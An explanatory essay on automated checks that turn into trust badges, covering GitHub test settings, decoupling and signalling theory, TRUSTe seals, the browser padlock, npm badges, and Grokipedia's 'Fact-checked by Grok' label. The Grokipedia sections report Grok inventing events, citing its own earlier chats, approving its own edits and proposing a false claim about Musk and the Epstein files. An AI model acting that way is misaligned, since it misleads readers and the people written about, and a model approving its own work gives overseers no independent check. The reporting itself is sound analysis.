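# When automated verification becomes a credibility signal instead of a real check

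## What an automated check is and how it becomes a badge

An automated check is a test, run wholly or partly by software, that compares an item with a stated requirement. The item can be a news article, an AI model, a piece of code or a company's security controls. Organisations run such checks to catch their own mistakes, and many also advertise them. A publisher puts an "AI fact-checked" label on an article, an AI developer prints test scores beside a new model, and a software company displays a certificate on its home page. Readers usually see only the badge. They have to trust that somebody ran the test, that the result could have been bad, and that a bad result would have made a difference. When one of those assumptions is false, the badge can still raise trust in work the check did not improve, even if nobody lied.

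### A test on a tax calculator

Software testing is a good place to learn the vocabulary because its parts are simple and the companies that make the tools document them publicly. Suppose a small team maintains a free program that calculates sales tax for online shops. The team keeps its code on GitHub, a site where developers store code and review one another's changes. It also uses continuous integration, which means that whenever a developer proposes a change, a server rebuilds the program and runs the tests. One test feeds the program 200 sample purchases for which the team already knows the correct tax.

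That test is the check. Its verdict is the result it returns, which can be a pass, a fail, or a score such as 197 out of 200. The threshold is the score or condition that separates a pass from a fail, here 200 out of 200. The team could set it at 150 instead, and the word "passed" would look the same. Someone then decides whether to release the new version, or a rule determines it. An override is a decision to release the version despite a failing verdict.

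A badge is any public sign that a check took place, such as a label, seal, score, certificate or sentence in a document. On GitHub, it is a small image, often near the top of a project's page, with the word "passing" or "failing" on it. It warns the team that something broke and makes an impression on visitors. Microsoft's *Examine workflow badges*, a training page for developers, covers both uses, but it lists "project credibility" first among its reasons for having a badge and recommends badges as "a communication tool that builds trust".

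A check is binding if its failure stops or changes the decision unless a named person overrides it on the record. It is advisory if the decision-maker can disregard the verdict without consequence. In *Enforcement Levels*, the software company HashiCorp makes a finer distinction for Sentinel, its tool for enforcing rules on changes to computer systems. An "advisory" rule may fail, and the user gets a warning or the system logs one. A "soft mandatory" rule must pass unless someone overrides it, and that person cannot later deny having done so. A "hard mandatory" rule must pass, and the only way around it is to remove the rule. Both mandatory levels are binding in the sense used here.

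Two details of that scheme matter well beyond HashiCorp's customers: the default level is advisory, and the operator sets the level outside the rule. The same rule can therefore trigger a warning at one company and block without exception at another, so someone who reads only the rule cannot tell whether it is binding.

The tax team can mark its test as a required check, so that developers cannot merge a change into the main code, from which the team makes its releases, until the test passes. Suppose the program starts getting three Canadian purchases wrong, the team is busy, and a developer adds the line `continue-on-error: true` to the settings. According to GitHub, a job can then pass even though a step inside it failed, and a similar line lets a whole run pass even though one of its jobs failed. The test still runs, finds the three wrong amounts and writes them to a log. But the badge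 shows the status of the whole run, so the project page still displays "tests passing", and visitors can no longer use the badge to tell good versions from bad ones.

### Five links from the test to the reader

For the badge to deserve a visitor's trust, five things have to hold, in this order. Each comes with an invented failure.

1. The team runs the test on the item it actually releases. *Failure: the team tests the program on Monday, rewrites the rounding code on Tuesday and releases it on Wednesday.*
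2. The verdict can be a fail. *Failure: the file of sample purchases is empty, so every version passes.*
3. A fail changes the decision. *Failure: the test finds three wrong amounts, and the team releases the program that afternoon as planned.*
4. The badge reports the verdict truthfully. *Failure: the test fails, and the project page displays "tests passing".*
5. An outsider can discover a mismatch. *Failure: the only record of the three wrong amounts is a log that nobody outside the team can open.*

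Ordinary settings can break most of these links, including the one that concerns which version the team tested. According to GitHub's *Adding a workflow status badge*, the badge normally shows the status of the default branch, the main line of the project's code. If no test has ever run there, it shows the most recent run on any branch, which might be somebody's side experiment. GitHub applies a stricter rule when developers merge a change, because a pass on an earlier version of the change does not satisfy the requirement for a later one.

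A check can also pass without running. According to GitHub's *Status checks*, a skipped job reports "Success" and does not block a merge, even if the team has marked it as required. This applies when a condition in the settings skips a single job. If a filter skips the whole workflow, GitHub leaves the check "pending" and the merge stays blocked.

It is harder to establish how often teams let a failing verdict stand. *Continuous Integration Theater* (Felidré, Furtado and colleagues, 2019) examined 1,270 open-source projects with test records from 2012 to 2016. In 85% of them, at least one broken build (a version that failed to assemble or failed its tests) took more than four days to fix. In projects of under 1,000 lines of code, these slow repairs took 40 days on average. The 85% figure is only suggestive, because a single slow repair is enough for a project to be counted, and a broken build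 does not prove that anyone released the broken version. Felidré, Furtado and colleagues conclude only that maintainers may be ignoring the build's status and perhaps shipping bugs.

Their title comes from practitioners, who use the phrase for teams that have continuous integration tools but only the illusion of the practice. *Monitoring Continuous Integration Practices in Industry* (2025) still uses the phrase, and describes a tool that sends teams weekly alerts about their habits. One of the tool's measures is the median time that broken builds stay broken. This is zero for any period in which nothing broke, so a project whose tests cannot fail would get a perfect score on this measure.

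According to GitHub, anyone with permission to change a project's code can also set the state of any of its status checks by hand, so the state shown may be false. Whether an outsider would notice depends on which records they can open. Microsoft advises developers to link the badge to the details of the run, which helps suspicious visitors while the data lasts. GitHub archives data on checks after 400 days and deletes it permanently ten days later.

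### Where the idea comes from

Sociologists call this gap decoupling, the separation of an organisation's formal procedures from what it does in practice. *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) is the classic statement of the theory.

Meyer and Rowan start by observing that a society has settled ideas about what a proper organisation has, such as a personnel department, a safety programme and recognised accounting methods. They call these ideas "myths", meaning rules that people take for granted, not necessarily false ones. An organisation that adopts them gains legitimacy, which brings money and better odds of survival, whether or not the procedures improve the work. But the rules are too general to fit every case, so following them strictly often makes the work less efficient. Close inspection makes things worse because it records where the work departs from the rules.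 The stable solution is to keep the formal structure without making the work conform to it. Managers delegate to professionals, leave goals vague and avoid collecting data on results. In one of the paper's examples, "Hospitals treat, not cure, patients." The arrangement depends on a general assumption of good faith, which outsiders share. Accrediting agencies and boards of trustees, for example, take credentials at face value.

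The warn-only tax test fits this account well. The badge adds credibility even if the test never stops a release, and the warn-only setting lets the team keep the badge without delaying releases.

The paper's main limit is that it is theoretical. Meyer and Rowan offer propositions for others to test, and they take no position on whether decoupled organisations are less effective overall. They also predict that such organisations will try to minimise inspection, which does not fit organisations that display badges, since these pay for inspection and publicise it. Meyer and Rowan accept that inspection can be ceremonial, but they do not explain why there should be so much of it.

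In *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification*, Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, describes the rapid growth of auditing in Britain and North America from the early 1980s, when medical, environmental, teaching and many other audits joined financial ones. He traces this growth to political demands for accountability and control. The book's best-known claim is that audits often reassure people more reliably than they inform them. Auditors tend to examine whether an organisation has a system of controls with the right records, and the public is reassured because an audit took place.

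*The Audit Society* is stronger on the spread of auditing than on the mechanism by which the effects of auditing "persist and mutate". Critics have pressed Power to explain that mechanism in detail. *Twenty-five years of the audit society* (Power, 2024) responds with a model of the audit trail that Power first published in 2021, and directs future research to small-scale processes inside organisations.

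Software changes one part of both accounts. Meyer and Rowan's hospitals protect themselves by not collecting embarrassing data. An automated test collects it on every run with almost no extra effort, so a failing result exists even when nobody acts on it. Outsiders' access to the records therefore matters more than it did in 1977.

Decoupling can also occur when everybody follows the procedure. In *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012), Bromley and Powell argue that the familiar gap between policy and practice has drawn attention away from a more common gap between means and ends, in which organisations do what their policies require but it is unclear whether doing so serves the purpose. The badges that some conferences award to papers after evaluating their code and data seem to be an example. In *Large Language Models for Software Engineering*, Siddiq, Islam-Gomes and colleagues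 (2025) examined 640 papers on the use of AI language models in programming. They concluded that badges often signal that the materials exist, but do not consistently guarantee that they run as they should or that others can reproduce the results later. A reader who takes an accurate badge to mean that the code works may therefore be mistaken.

### Inaccurate, fraudulent and unheeded checks

Suppose the tax team's page displays "tests passing", but a shop in Toronto finds that it has been overcharging customers. This can happen in three different ways, and people who complain about worthless badges often fail to distinguish them.

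The check may be inaccurate, in which case the team needs a better test. The 200 sample purchases might include no Canadian ones, so the test passes and the team releases the bug, sincerely believing the code works. Real projects are sometimes tested this thinly. Felidré and colleagues could find test coverage data for 51 of their projects. On average, the tests exercised about 79% of the code, but in one project they exercised 4%, and a pass there is hardly evidence about the other 96%.

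The check may be fraudulent. A developer might set the status to "success" by hand without running anything, or invent the score. A better test wouldn't help, because the developer never ran the existing one. It helps to have a record that outsiders can compare with the claim, and to penalize whoever faked the result.

The check may also be accurate but ignored. The test covers Canada, finds the three wrong amounts and returns a fail, but the team releases the software anyway. Doubling the number of sample purchases would not help, because the result doesn't affect the decision to release. The remedy is to make the check binding or stop advertising it as binding.

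An ignored check is sometimes a polite form of fraud, but not always. Meyer and Rowan insist that the confidence such ceremonies generate is "in no way fraudulent", since people who take part in them often commit themselves to making things work behind the scenes. There is also evidence that decoupling can be unplanned. *Faking it or muddling through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) studied 17 multinational companies through 359 interviews and found that firms under identical pressures separated policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. Where local units responded without coordination across the firm, the gap could be intentional or could simply emerge. The developer who added one line in a busy month created such a gap unintentionally. If the team later learns that the badge is wrong and leaves it up because it attracts users, the badge becomes deceptive even though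 the test has not changed.

An advisory check is legitimate when the organisation presents it as one. GitHub illustrates its setting with a team that tests its code on an experimental version of the underlying software, where a failure is useful to know about but doesn't need to stop work. A new test that still raises false alarms is also a good candidate for an advisory check, since making it binding too early would hold up sound releases. An honest badge for the tax team's warn-only test would read something like "197 of 200 amounts correct; failures do not block release".

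## What a badge tells a reader when failures can be overridden

Few badges come with a note about overrides. A visitor who sees only "tests passing" has to guess how often a version fails and gets the badge anyway, and how much they can rely on the badge depends on that rate.

Economists study this sort of guess under the name of signalling. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) asked what an employer can learn from an applicant's education when the employer cannot observe ability directly. LSE's lecture notes on the paper, *Signaling and Screening* (2009), give the key condition that the signal must cost less for more productive people. Suppose the better job is worth an extra $10,000, and each course costs an able student $1,000 in effort and a weaker student $2,000. If employers ask for seven courses, the able student enrols because the total cost is $7,000, but the weaker student doesn't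 because it would be $14,000. Any requirement from six to nine courses separates the two. If employers ask for only three, both students enrol and the diploma no longer distinguishes them.

A reader learns something from a badge only if it is harder to get for bad items than for good ones. An automated test takes almost no effort to run, so most of the difficulty has to come from the risk of failing it, and overrides reduce that risk.

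### How overrides dilute a pass

Say that every item is either good or bad. Good items pass the check with probability s and bad items with probability f. A share o of the items that fail get the badge anyway. A good item can then get the badge by passing, which has probability s, or by failing and benefiting from an override, which has probability (1 − s)o. The same goes for a bad item, with f in place of s. Dividing one total by the other gives the likelihood ratio, which is how many times likelier a good item is than a bad one to carry the badge:

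(s + (1 − s)o) / (f + (1 − f)o)

Under Bayes' rule, the odds that the item is good after the reader sees the badge equal the odds before seeing it multiplied by this ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

Suppose a decent check has s = 0.95 and f = 0.20, and 70% of the items in the market are good. The odds that an item is good start at 7 to 3. If no failed item gets the badge, the ratio is 0.95/0.20 = 4.75, which raises the odds to 33.25 to 3, so a badged item is good with probability 92%. The table shows the results of other override policies for 2,000 items, 1,400 good and 600 bad.

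| Failed items that get the badge | Good items with the badge | Bad items with the badge | Likelihood ratio | Chance that a badged item is good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,330 | 120 | 4.75 | 92% |
| Half, chosen at random | 1,365 | 360 | 1.63 | 79% |
| All | 1,400 | 600 | 1 | 70% |
| Only the false alarms | 1,400 | 120 | 5 | 92% |

Overriding half the failures makes the badge much less informative because most failures are bad items. The check fails 480 bad items and 70 good ones, so overriding a random half adds 240 bad items and only 35 good ones to the badged group. If every failure is overridden, everything gets the badge and a reader can learn nothing from it, however accurate the check is.

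A missing badge is equally informative whether the organisation overrides none of the failures or a random half. Every item without a badge failed the check, and about 13% of these items are good in both cases. Overriding half the failures only reduces the number of items without a badge from 550 to 275.

The last row of the table shows that overrides need not weaken the badge. A reviewer who overrides only the 70 false alarms gets every good item its badge and raises the ratio to 5. But this takes a very accurate reviewer. A reviewer who clears all 70 false alarms can also mistakenly clear six of the 480 bad items and still keep the ratio above 4.75, the ratio with no overrides. A seventh mistake pushes it below. An organisation might still accept a lower ratio to avoid holding back good work. Its readers would then need to know roughly how often it overrides failures, and which kinds.

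The calculations so far assume that makers of good and bad items are equally keen to have the badge. Makers of bad items may be keener, since they have more to gain from the credibility it gives them. If they seek the badge twice as often, the odds among applicants start at 7 to 6. With half the failures overridden, the odds rise to about 1.9 to 1, and a badged item is good with probability 65%. That is below the 70% a reader would have assumed without any information, so the badge ought to make the reader more suspicious. With these numbers, the badge counts against an item once the organisation overrides more than about 35% of failures. With no overrides, a badged item would still be good with probability 85%, even with this mix of applicants.

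### TRUSTe's privacy seal

Economists call this problem adverse selection, and Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, found it among websites that bought privacy seals from a company called TRUSTe. Edelman checked about half a million of the most popular websites against TRUSTe's member list. To judge whether a site deserved trust, Edelman used data from SiteAdvisor, a commercial service whose software tests websites. The software gives each sign-up form its own email address and counts the messages that arrive. It also takes the programs a site offers, installs them on a separate virtual computer, and scans for spyware.

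Of the 924 certified sites, 50 (5.4%) failed SiteAdvisor's tests, compared with 2.5% of the roughly 528,000 uncertified sites. Edelman's counts give a likelihood ratio of about 0.45, meaning that trustworthy sites were less than half as likely to carry the seal as untrustworthy ones. The gap remained when Edelman controlled for traffic and type of site, and also among sites with downloads or sign-up forms, which have more ways to fail the tests.

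TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' self-assessments, and its rules did not limit how much email a site could send or forbid it to bundle advertising software with downloads. TRUSTe concluded that none of 3,416 user complaints after January 2003 required a member to change anything.

In theory, users should learn to ignore such a seal, and websites should then stop paying for it. Edelman suggests that users learn slowly, so dubious sites that join later benefit from the reputation of earlier members. The membership lists fit this explanation. Across all members, not only popular sites, none of the 28 sites certified in January 1998 was untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of the 1,554 certified in January 2006. However, Edelman had no record of the sites' earlier behaviour and had to assume that they had always behaved as they did at the time of the study.

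A rival seal from BBBOnLine, part of the Better Business Bureau network, did better, with only three of its 287 sites in the sample (about 1%) failing. Edelman notes that industry sources credit its more detailed evaluation of applicants. However, three sites are very little evidence, and the seal's advantage was not statistically significant. The evaluations were also slow. BBBOnLine had issued only 631 certificates, and it later closed the programme to new applicants.

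TRUSTe (2006) disputed an early version of the study, replying that 12% of applicants did not earn certification and that every certified site had to change something first. It also objected that SiteAdvisor was no authority on privacy and sometimes erred towards calling sites untrustworthy, whereas an accreditation programme errs the other way. Edelman had named four dubious members. TRUSTe wrote that two of them had left the programme and that a third had never been certified and was listed because of a database error.

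The database error is a problem for a study that relied on the list, but more than half of the 50 untrustworthy sites would have to be similar errors to close the gap. The 12% figure doesn't settle much, because the likelihood ratio depends on which applicants TRUSTe turned away. The claim about changes could well be true, but certification might improve every site that applies and still leave the certified group worse than average if the applicants were bad enough to begin with. Those improvements would be to TRUSTe's credit, but they wouldn't help a shopper decide whether to trust the seal.

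The complaint about SiteAdvisor is harder to dismiss, because a site could fully follow its published privacy policy, send its users hundreds of emails a week and still properly keep its seal. Edelman concedes that SiteAdvisor's measurements match TRUSTe's rules imperfectly, but argues that users took the seal as a general sign of good business practice. (The paper discloses that Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.) If Edelman is right about the users, part of the problem was that people thought TRUSTe checked more than it did.

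The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, later brought a case that avoided this dispute, because it concerned whether TRUSTe carried out its reviews at all. According to the FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of True Ultimate Standards Everywhere, Inc*, TRUSTe's published requirements promised that it would recertify every member annually, but in over 1,000 instances between 2006 and January 2013 it conducted no annual review. A site cannot fail a review that nobody conducts, so for the reader a skipped review is equivalent to overriding every failure. Even a careful consumer would have had trouble noticing, because the "click-to-verify" seal that members had to display led to a page on TRUSTe's own website. That page showed the member's name and the seal's validity date, and linked to the requirements that promised an annual review.

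The FTC announced in November 2014 that TRUSTe had agreed to settle, pay $200,000 and stop misrepresenting its certification process. The complaint does not allege that the unreviewed sites had broken TRUSTe's rules, so it cannot be used to work out how many seals were undeserved. TRUSTe settled again in 2017, this time with New York's attorney general. The law firm Hunton (2017) reports the allegation that TRUSTe had failed to scan the children's pages of "most or all" of 32 customers for tracking technology. TRUSTe's chief executive responded that the investigation concerned the period before the FTC's order, according to MediaPost's *TRUSTe Settles Probe Over Children's Privacy Certifications*.

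### Why certifiers publish so little

Edelman points out that TRUSTe's low standards match a prediction from economic theory. Lizzeri (1999), in *Information revelation and certification intermediaries*, modelled a certifier that learns how good a seller's product is and then chooses what to tell buyers. In a class of markets, a monopoly certifier does best by revealing only whether quality is above some minimal standard, and it can still capture a large share of the gains from trade. The intuition is that buyers think the worst of a seller with no certificate, so even mediocre sellers will pay for one, and the certifier gains little by separating the mediocre from the excellent. Competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure. The prediction also weakens when sellers choose how much to invest in quality. *Opacity and honest certification* (2013) explains that a certifier must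 then reveal something to give them a reason to invest. Still, many certifiers publish only a pass. According to *Coarse Grades*, an economics paper on how certifiers report quality, pass/fail certifiers such as Underwriters Laboratory typically keep the exact test results confidential. America's voluntary Energy Star label shows only that a home product met a standard for low energy use, while the EnergyGuide label, which is mandatory for large appliances, gives the actual consumption. A certifier that profits from withholding scores presumably has no reason to volunteer its override rate either, though Lizzeri's model does not cover overrides.

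### The browser padlock

A badge can also mislead when the check works and nobody overrides it. From the 1990s, web browsers displayed a padlock beside the address of any page that loaded over HTTPS, the encrypted form of the web's basic protocol. The browser automatically verified that the site had a valid certificate for the domain name in the address bar, and that outsiders could not read or alter the traffic. It did not check whether the domain's owner was honest, so a fraudster who registered a plausible domain name and got a certificate for it would pass legitimately.

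Many users think the browser padlock means more than a secure connection. Von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark (2022), in *It builds trust with the customers*, surveyed 1,880 American Chrome users. Only 11% took the padlock to mean a secure connection and nothing else. Another 59% expected other protections as well, and 30% expected other things instead, such as protection from phishing (fake sites that steal passwords). About half thought the padlock meant they could safely enter data on the site.

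The three researchers, who worked at Google, also showed respondents a mock-up of an unfamiliar online shop. With the padlock, 74% said they would probably continue with their order, compared with 50% without it. Among respondents who saw the padlock and mentioned it when explaining their judgement, 88% of those who misunderstood the icon found the shop trustworthy, as did 75% of those who understood it.

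These figures probably exaggerate the padlock's influence on real shopping. As von Zezschwitz and colleagues acknowledge, the survey asked people to think about security, which shoppers seldom do unprompted. They also cite an earlier experiment by Schechter and colleagues with simulated online banking, in which every participant entered a password even though the padlock was missing. The evidence that people misread the icon is much stronger than the evidence that it changes what they do. Carroll's later study, *Do you know what the padlock icon on your web browser means?*, found even less understanding, reporting that only 5% of UK adults knew what the icon meant.

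Meanwhile, the padlock was becoming less useful for telling good sites from bad ones. In their presentation of the study, von Zezschwitz and colleagues quote a security firm's estimate that 82.7% of phishing attacks in early 2021 used the certificates that produce a padlock. If 95% of honest sites had one too, the likelihood ratio would be about 1.15, and seeing a padlock should have raised a user's confidence in a site only from 70% to 73%. The check was as accurate as before, but phishers had started to pass it, much as both students enrol when the course requirement is low.

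According to Chromium Blog's *An Update on the Lock Icon* (2023), Google first tried redrawing the padlock in 2016 because its research showed that many users misunderstood it. Five years later, the 11% figure showed that they still did. Chrome was due to replace the padlock with a "tune" icon in September 2023. Google chose this icon because it does not imply that a site is trustworthy, looks more clickable, and is already associated with settings and controls. By 2023, over 95% of page loads in Chrome on Windows used HTTPS, so a badge for passing gave users little information. Chrome continued to mark unencrypted pages as insecure.

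### Live and static badges on npm

The npm registry, a public collection of reusable JavaScript code, offers something close to a natural comparison between badges that depend on a test and badges that merely assert something. Each package has a description page where its maintainers can display badges. *Adding Sparkle to Social Coding* (Trockman, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) examined 294,941 packages and found at least one badge on 46% of them. Some badges report a live analysis, such as whether the latest version passed its tests or how much of the code the tests cover. Others look up a readily available fact, such as the number of downloads, or just make a statement, such as "PRs welcome", which invites people to propose changes.

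In a small survey that accompanied the study, 88% of the 32 maintainers who answered agreed that the presence of badges indicates quality, compared with 53% of the 57 outside contributors.

The badges that depend on a test mostly deserved that confidence. Trockman and colleagues found no test code in 39% of all packages, but 93.5% of those with a quality-assurance badge had some. After adjustment for visible differences such as size and popularity, packages with such a badge had 18 times higher odds of having tests. Among packages that had tests, those with the badge had test suites only about 18% larger, so the badge was a much better guide to whether tests existed than to how extensive they were.

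The results were less clear-cut for dependencies, the other packages that a package needs in order to work. The odds that all of them were up to date were 27% higher if the package had a badge that tracks them, but also 17% higher if it had an information badge, which might only display a licence or version number. Trockman and colleagues suspect that maintainers often add badges during a general clean-up, when they update other things too. Dependencies became much more up to date around the month when a package got its first badge of either sort. They then gradually went out of date again, but about 80% more slowly in packages with a tracking badge.

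Packages with a support badge took 30% longer to close reported problems than packages without one. Many of these badges simply link to a chat room, and maintainers may have been answering questions there instead. The comparison covered only 826 packages.

All of these results are correlations, and they mix the effect of the badge with that of the tool behind it. Trockman and colleagues also recorded only whether a badge was present, not the value it displayed. A package with a "failing" badge therefore counted the same as one with a "passing" badge, and the study measures what readers can infer from a maintainer's willingness to display a live result. That willingness may be informative, because the maintainer of a badly tested package has little reason to put up a live badge that would show visitors a low number. TRUSTe's seal, by contrast, looked equally reassuring on every site, so dubious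 sites had at least as much reason to want it as honest ones.

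## Labels that say an AI has checked the facts

Grokipedia is an online encyclopedia that Elon Musk's company xAI launched on 27 October 2025 as a rival to Wikipedia. Its articles are written and edited by xAI's chatbot, Grok, rather than by volunteers. Many carry the line "Fact-checked by Grok", followed by how long ago this happened. Readers don't learn from the label which claims Grok tested, which sources it consulted, whether any claim failed, or what Grok changed afterwards.

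### What the label leaves out

Grokipedia's article on the Canadian singer Feist shows why those details matter. In *Musk's AI-powered Grokipedia*, a report for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, Tuquero (2025) found that the article copied Wikipedia's text and added a sentence saying that Feist's father died in May 2021. The sentence cited a Vice ranking of Canadian indie rock songs from 2017, when he was still alive. "Fact-checked by Grok" above a sentence like that could mean that Grok misread the Vice page, found support elsewhere but cited the wrong page, or never checked the claim. A reader would want to know which, because a wrong link is a much smaller worry than an unchecked claim.

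Musk has described the process loosely. According to Tuquero, Musk said on a podcast that his team had told Grok to go through the top million Wikipedia articles and "add, modify and delete". This meant researching the rest of the public internet, fixing mistakes and adding context. He said he aimed to exceed Wikipedia "by several orders of magnitude in breadth, depth and accuracy".

Musk was describing editing, which presumably includes some checking, but he mentioned no standard that an article has to meet and no consequence for an article that falls short. The same model also adds the material and checks it, so whatever leads Grok to write a false sentence may also lead it to approve that sentence. If every Grokipedia article gets the label, the label has a likelihood ratio of 1, and a reader should trust a labelled article only as much as they already trust Grokipedia.

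### Where the articles and their sources come from

Outsiders can at least measure what the process produced. In *What did Elon change?*, Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025) downloaded 99.8% of Grokipedia's articles (883,858) in the site's first days and compared them with the Wikipedia articles of the same title. About 56% carried a notice that they were adapted from Wikipedia under a Creative Commons licence, which allows copying with credit. The rest had no notice, and Grok seems to have rewritten them more freely.

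To measure similarity, the two Cornell Tech researchers cut every article into overlapping passages of 250 tokens (words or pieces of words). A small Google model turned each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings got similar lists. On this measure, where identical passages score 1, the licensed articles averaged 0.90 and the unlicensed ones 0.77. Some unlicensed articles contained exact copies too. The one on an Indian power station kept Wikipedia's typo, "Commissioned on 1996".

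So on much of the site, the label sits above text that Wikipedia's volunteers had already written and sourced. The text may well be accurate, but Grok gets the credit, and readers can lose the sources. Tuquero found that Grokipedia's article about Monday was a 96% match for Wikipedia's, according to a plagiarism checker, but had none of its 22 references.

The rewritten articles are better evidence of Grok's own judgement. Wikipedia's editors keep a list of 880 web domains whose reliability they have often discussed, and Triedman and Mantzarlis used it to grade the citations on both sites.

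| Measure | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Citations to "generally reliable" sources | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| Citations to "generally unreliable" sources | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| Citations to "blacklisted" sources | 0.04% | 0.1% |
| Articles with at least one blacklisted source | 0.6% | 5.5% |
| The same, only for articles without the licence notice | 0.9% | 11.7% |

Articles without the notice were also 3.2 times as likely as their Wikipedia counterparts to cite a generally unreliable source. Of Grokipedia's articles on controversial topics, 21.7% cited a blacklisted source.

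Grokipedia's articles are much longer and cite about twice as many sources, so each has more chances to include a bad one. Length explains part of the difference, but not the first three rows, which are shares of all citations. A more serious objection is that the list records the opinions of Wikipedia's editors, and Musk built Grokipedia because he distrusts those opinions. (Triedman also works part-time as a contractor for Wikimedia Enterprise, as the paper discloses.) Triedman and Mantzarlis therefore repeated the comparison with ratings from outside Wikipedia, and the lowest-rated domains again made up three times as large a share of citations on Grokipedia as on Wikipedia. Neither set of ratings covers most of the sources the two sites cite, and a poor source can still be right about a particular fact.

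Some of the citations are a problem for the label whatever one thinks of Wikipedia, because if Grok checks an article against them, it is relying on its own earlier answers. Triedman and Mantzarlis found 1,050 links to conversations with Grok that users had shared. The article on Guy Verhofstadt, a former Belgian prime minister, cites one of these to support a sentence in its opening section. In that conversation, a user asked Grok to "dig up some dirt" on him, and Grok ended its reply by describing the dirt as "some solid, some speculative".

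### Counting the errors

The best evidence on false statements, which none of those figures measure, comes from people who know an article's subject extremely well. Bill Adair, who created PolitiFact and teaches journalism at Duke University, read Grokipedia's two articles about people named Bill Adair, both of which carried the label. In *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, Adair (2026) reports 32 errors in the 5,600-word article about himself, or about one every 175 words. Grok seemed to have invented seven of them outright. The other article merged Adair with a baseball player and manager who died in 2002, and it had too many errors for Adair to count.

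Two articles are too few to generalize from, and Adair might have gotten better or worse results with other names. Adair also credits Grok with finding details in obscure parts of the internet and adding context that Wikipedia lacks. Wikipedia's 700-word article on Adair contained no errors, but it dwelt on trivial events and included no criticism of Adair's work.

Human fact-checkers also make mistakes. In its report on Grokipedia, PolitiFact wrongly faulted the site's account of the order of the Nobel Prize ceremony. PolitiFact removed the passage and added a dated correction explaining the error. The label "Fact-checked by Grok" gives readers no such information about any of the sentences beneath it.

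### Removing an invented passage

Charlie Savage, a reporter at *The New York Times*, had a worse problem than Adair's. Grokipedia's article on him described a dispute that never took place, involving two articles that never existed. According to Grokipedia, a writer at the conservative magazine *National Review* published an article on 4 August 2020 accusing Savage of quoting selectively from a plea agreement in a *Times* article of 30 July.

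In *Fixing Grokipedia's Fake News*, Savage describes the two attempts it took to remove the passage. Savage had written a blog post about the inventions, and a reader using the pseudonym Virginia Belmont asked Grok to review the post and correct the article. Grok rejected the request because it was too vague and because the post came from the article's own subject, without independent confirmation. Savage concedes that this is reasonable as a general policy, but the victim of an invention can't provide such confirmation, because no authoritative source reports that an event never happened.

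On the second attempt, Belmont focused on the one passage and added a Justice Department press release about the plea. The plea agreement did not exist until 19 August, after both of the supposed articles. This time Grok deleted the passage. It also called Savage's blog post reliable because it came from the article's subject, though it had treated that as a reason to doubt the post the first time.

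The second request was narrower and had better evidence, so a different decision is defensible, but the reversal on the blog post is harder to defend. The larger problem is that Grok published a passage about two nonexistent articles, then required independent evidence before removing it. Savage was lucky that the passage included a date that a public document could contradict. Checking whether the two articles existed would have caught the error before publication. Savage eventually got Grok to fix or delete most of the false claims, but someone with less time or a less documented life might not have.

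### What changed during 2026

Grokipedia publishes some verdicts, but not on the label. Users can suggest edits, Grok accepts or rejects them, and each article has a public log of the decisions. *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (*Columbia Journalism Review*, 2026) reports an analysis of these decisions by the Tow Center, a research centre at Columbia University. Grok accepted 70% of the suggestions from people. But by early 2026, Grok was submitting more than three-quarters of all suggestions itself, and it accepted about two-thirds of those.

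Grok can reject edits, even ones it proposed itself, and that counts in Grokipedia's favour. But this doesn't show that it rejects the right ones. On 31 January, Grok proposed adding to Musk's article that he had never appeared in the Epstein files, the records on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. The day before, the US government had released a batch of the files that mentioned Musk several times.

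The log then became hard to trust. DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*, traced the problem to an apparent mass rewrite of the encyclopedia on 14 March. Each suggestion pointed to a highlighted passage, and when the rewrite changed those passages, the software relabelled many approved suggestions as rejected. Nine of the ten launch-week edits to the article on the actress Prunella Scales now appear in the log as rejected, although the article seems to include them.

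The decisions stopped after 24 April. DiResta and Robertson examined 34,519 pages with suggested edits and found no decisions from the following three months, while 13,002 suggestions were still "in review". They also compared archived copies of about 480 pages from before and after that date to check whether Grok was still making edits that weren't visible, and found no changes to the article text. The article on SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, still didn't mention that its shares had begun trading in June. By then the site had more than six million articles and an estimated 6.7 million visits that month.

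The date of the check is the useful part of the label in a period like this, because a reader can work out that a check from April doesn't cover a share sale in June. But an old date doesn't show whether the next check is due tomorrow or the whole system has stopped, and users had to discover the stoppage for themselves.

Updates resumed in late September, according to Adair, and version 0.3 followed around 1 October. *马斯克的AI维基百科Grokipedia推出v0.3版本* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes a redesigned home page that lists the latest edits and a live page that shows more of them at once. The articles looked much as before. Both changes make it easier to watch Grok edit, but a list of edits leaves out the claims Grok tested and kept, as well as those it never tested. Adair's count of 32 errors dates from a month later.

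### How accurate AI fact-checks are

The check behind a vague label could still be good, so it matters how well Grok evaluates specific claims. Users of X, Musk's social network, constantly ask Grok in replies whether a post is true. *Fact-check?* (2026), a paper on such requests, cites a count by Renault and colleagues of 1,555,275 requests in English to Grok and to Perplexity, a competing AI assistant, between February and September 2025. Some users only want to mock the post's author, but most seem to have real doubts.

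Renault, Mosleh and Rand, in *@Grok Is This True?*, compared answers from Grok and Perplexity with the ratings of professional fact-checkers. In an early version of the study, with 100 posts, Grok agreed with a fact-checker 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0% of the time. Later results, cited in *Fact-check?*, cover 188 posts and three hired fact-checkers. In these, Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time.

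Professional fact-checkers disagreed with one another about as often as Grok disagreed with them, presumably because many of the posts were hard to rate. The 57.9% figure is therefore not an accuracy score, and it doesn't show that Grok is wrong four times in ten. In the later figures, Grok's ratings matched a fact-checker's nearly as well as another fact-checker's did. Models have improved a great deal since Grok-3, so these numbers probably understate what a current model can do.

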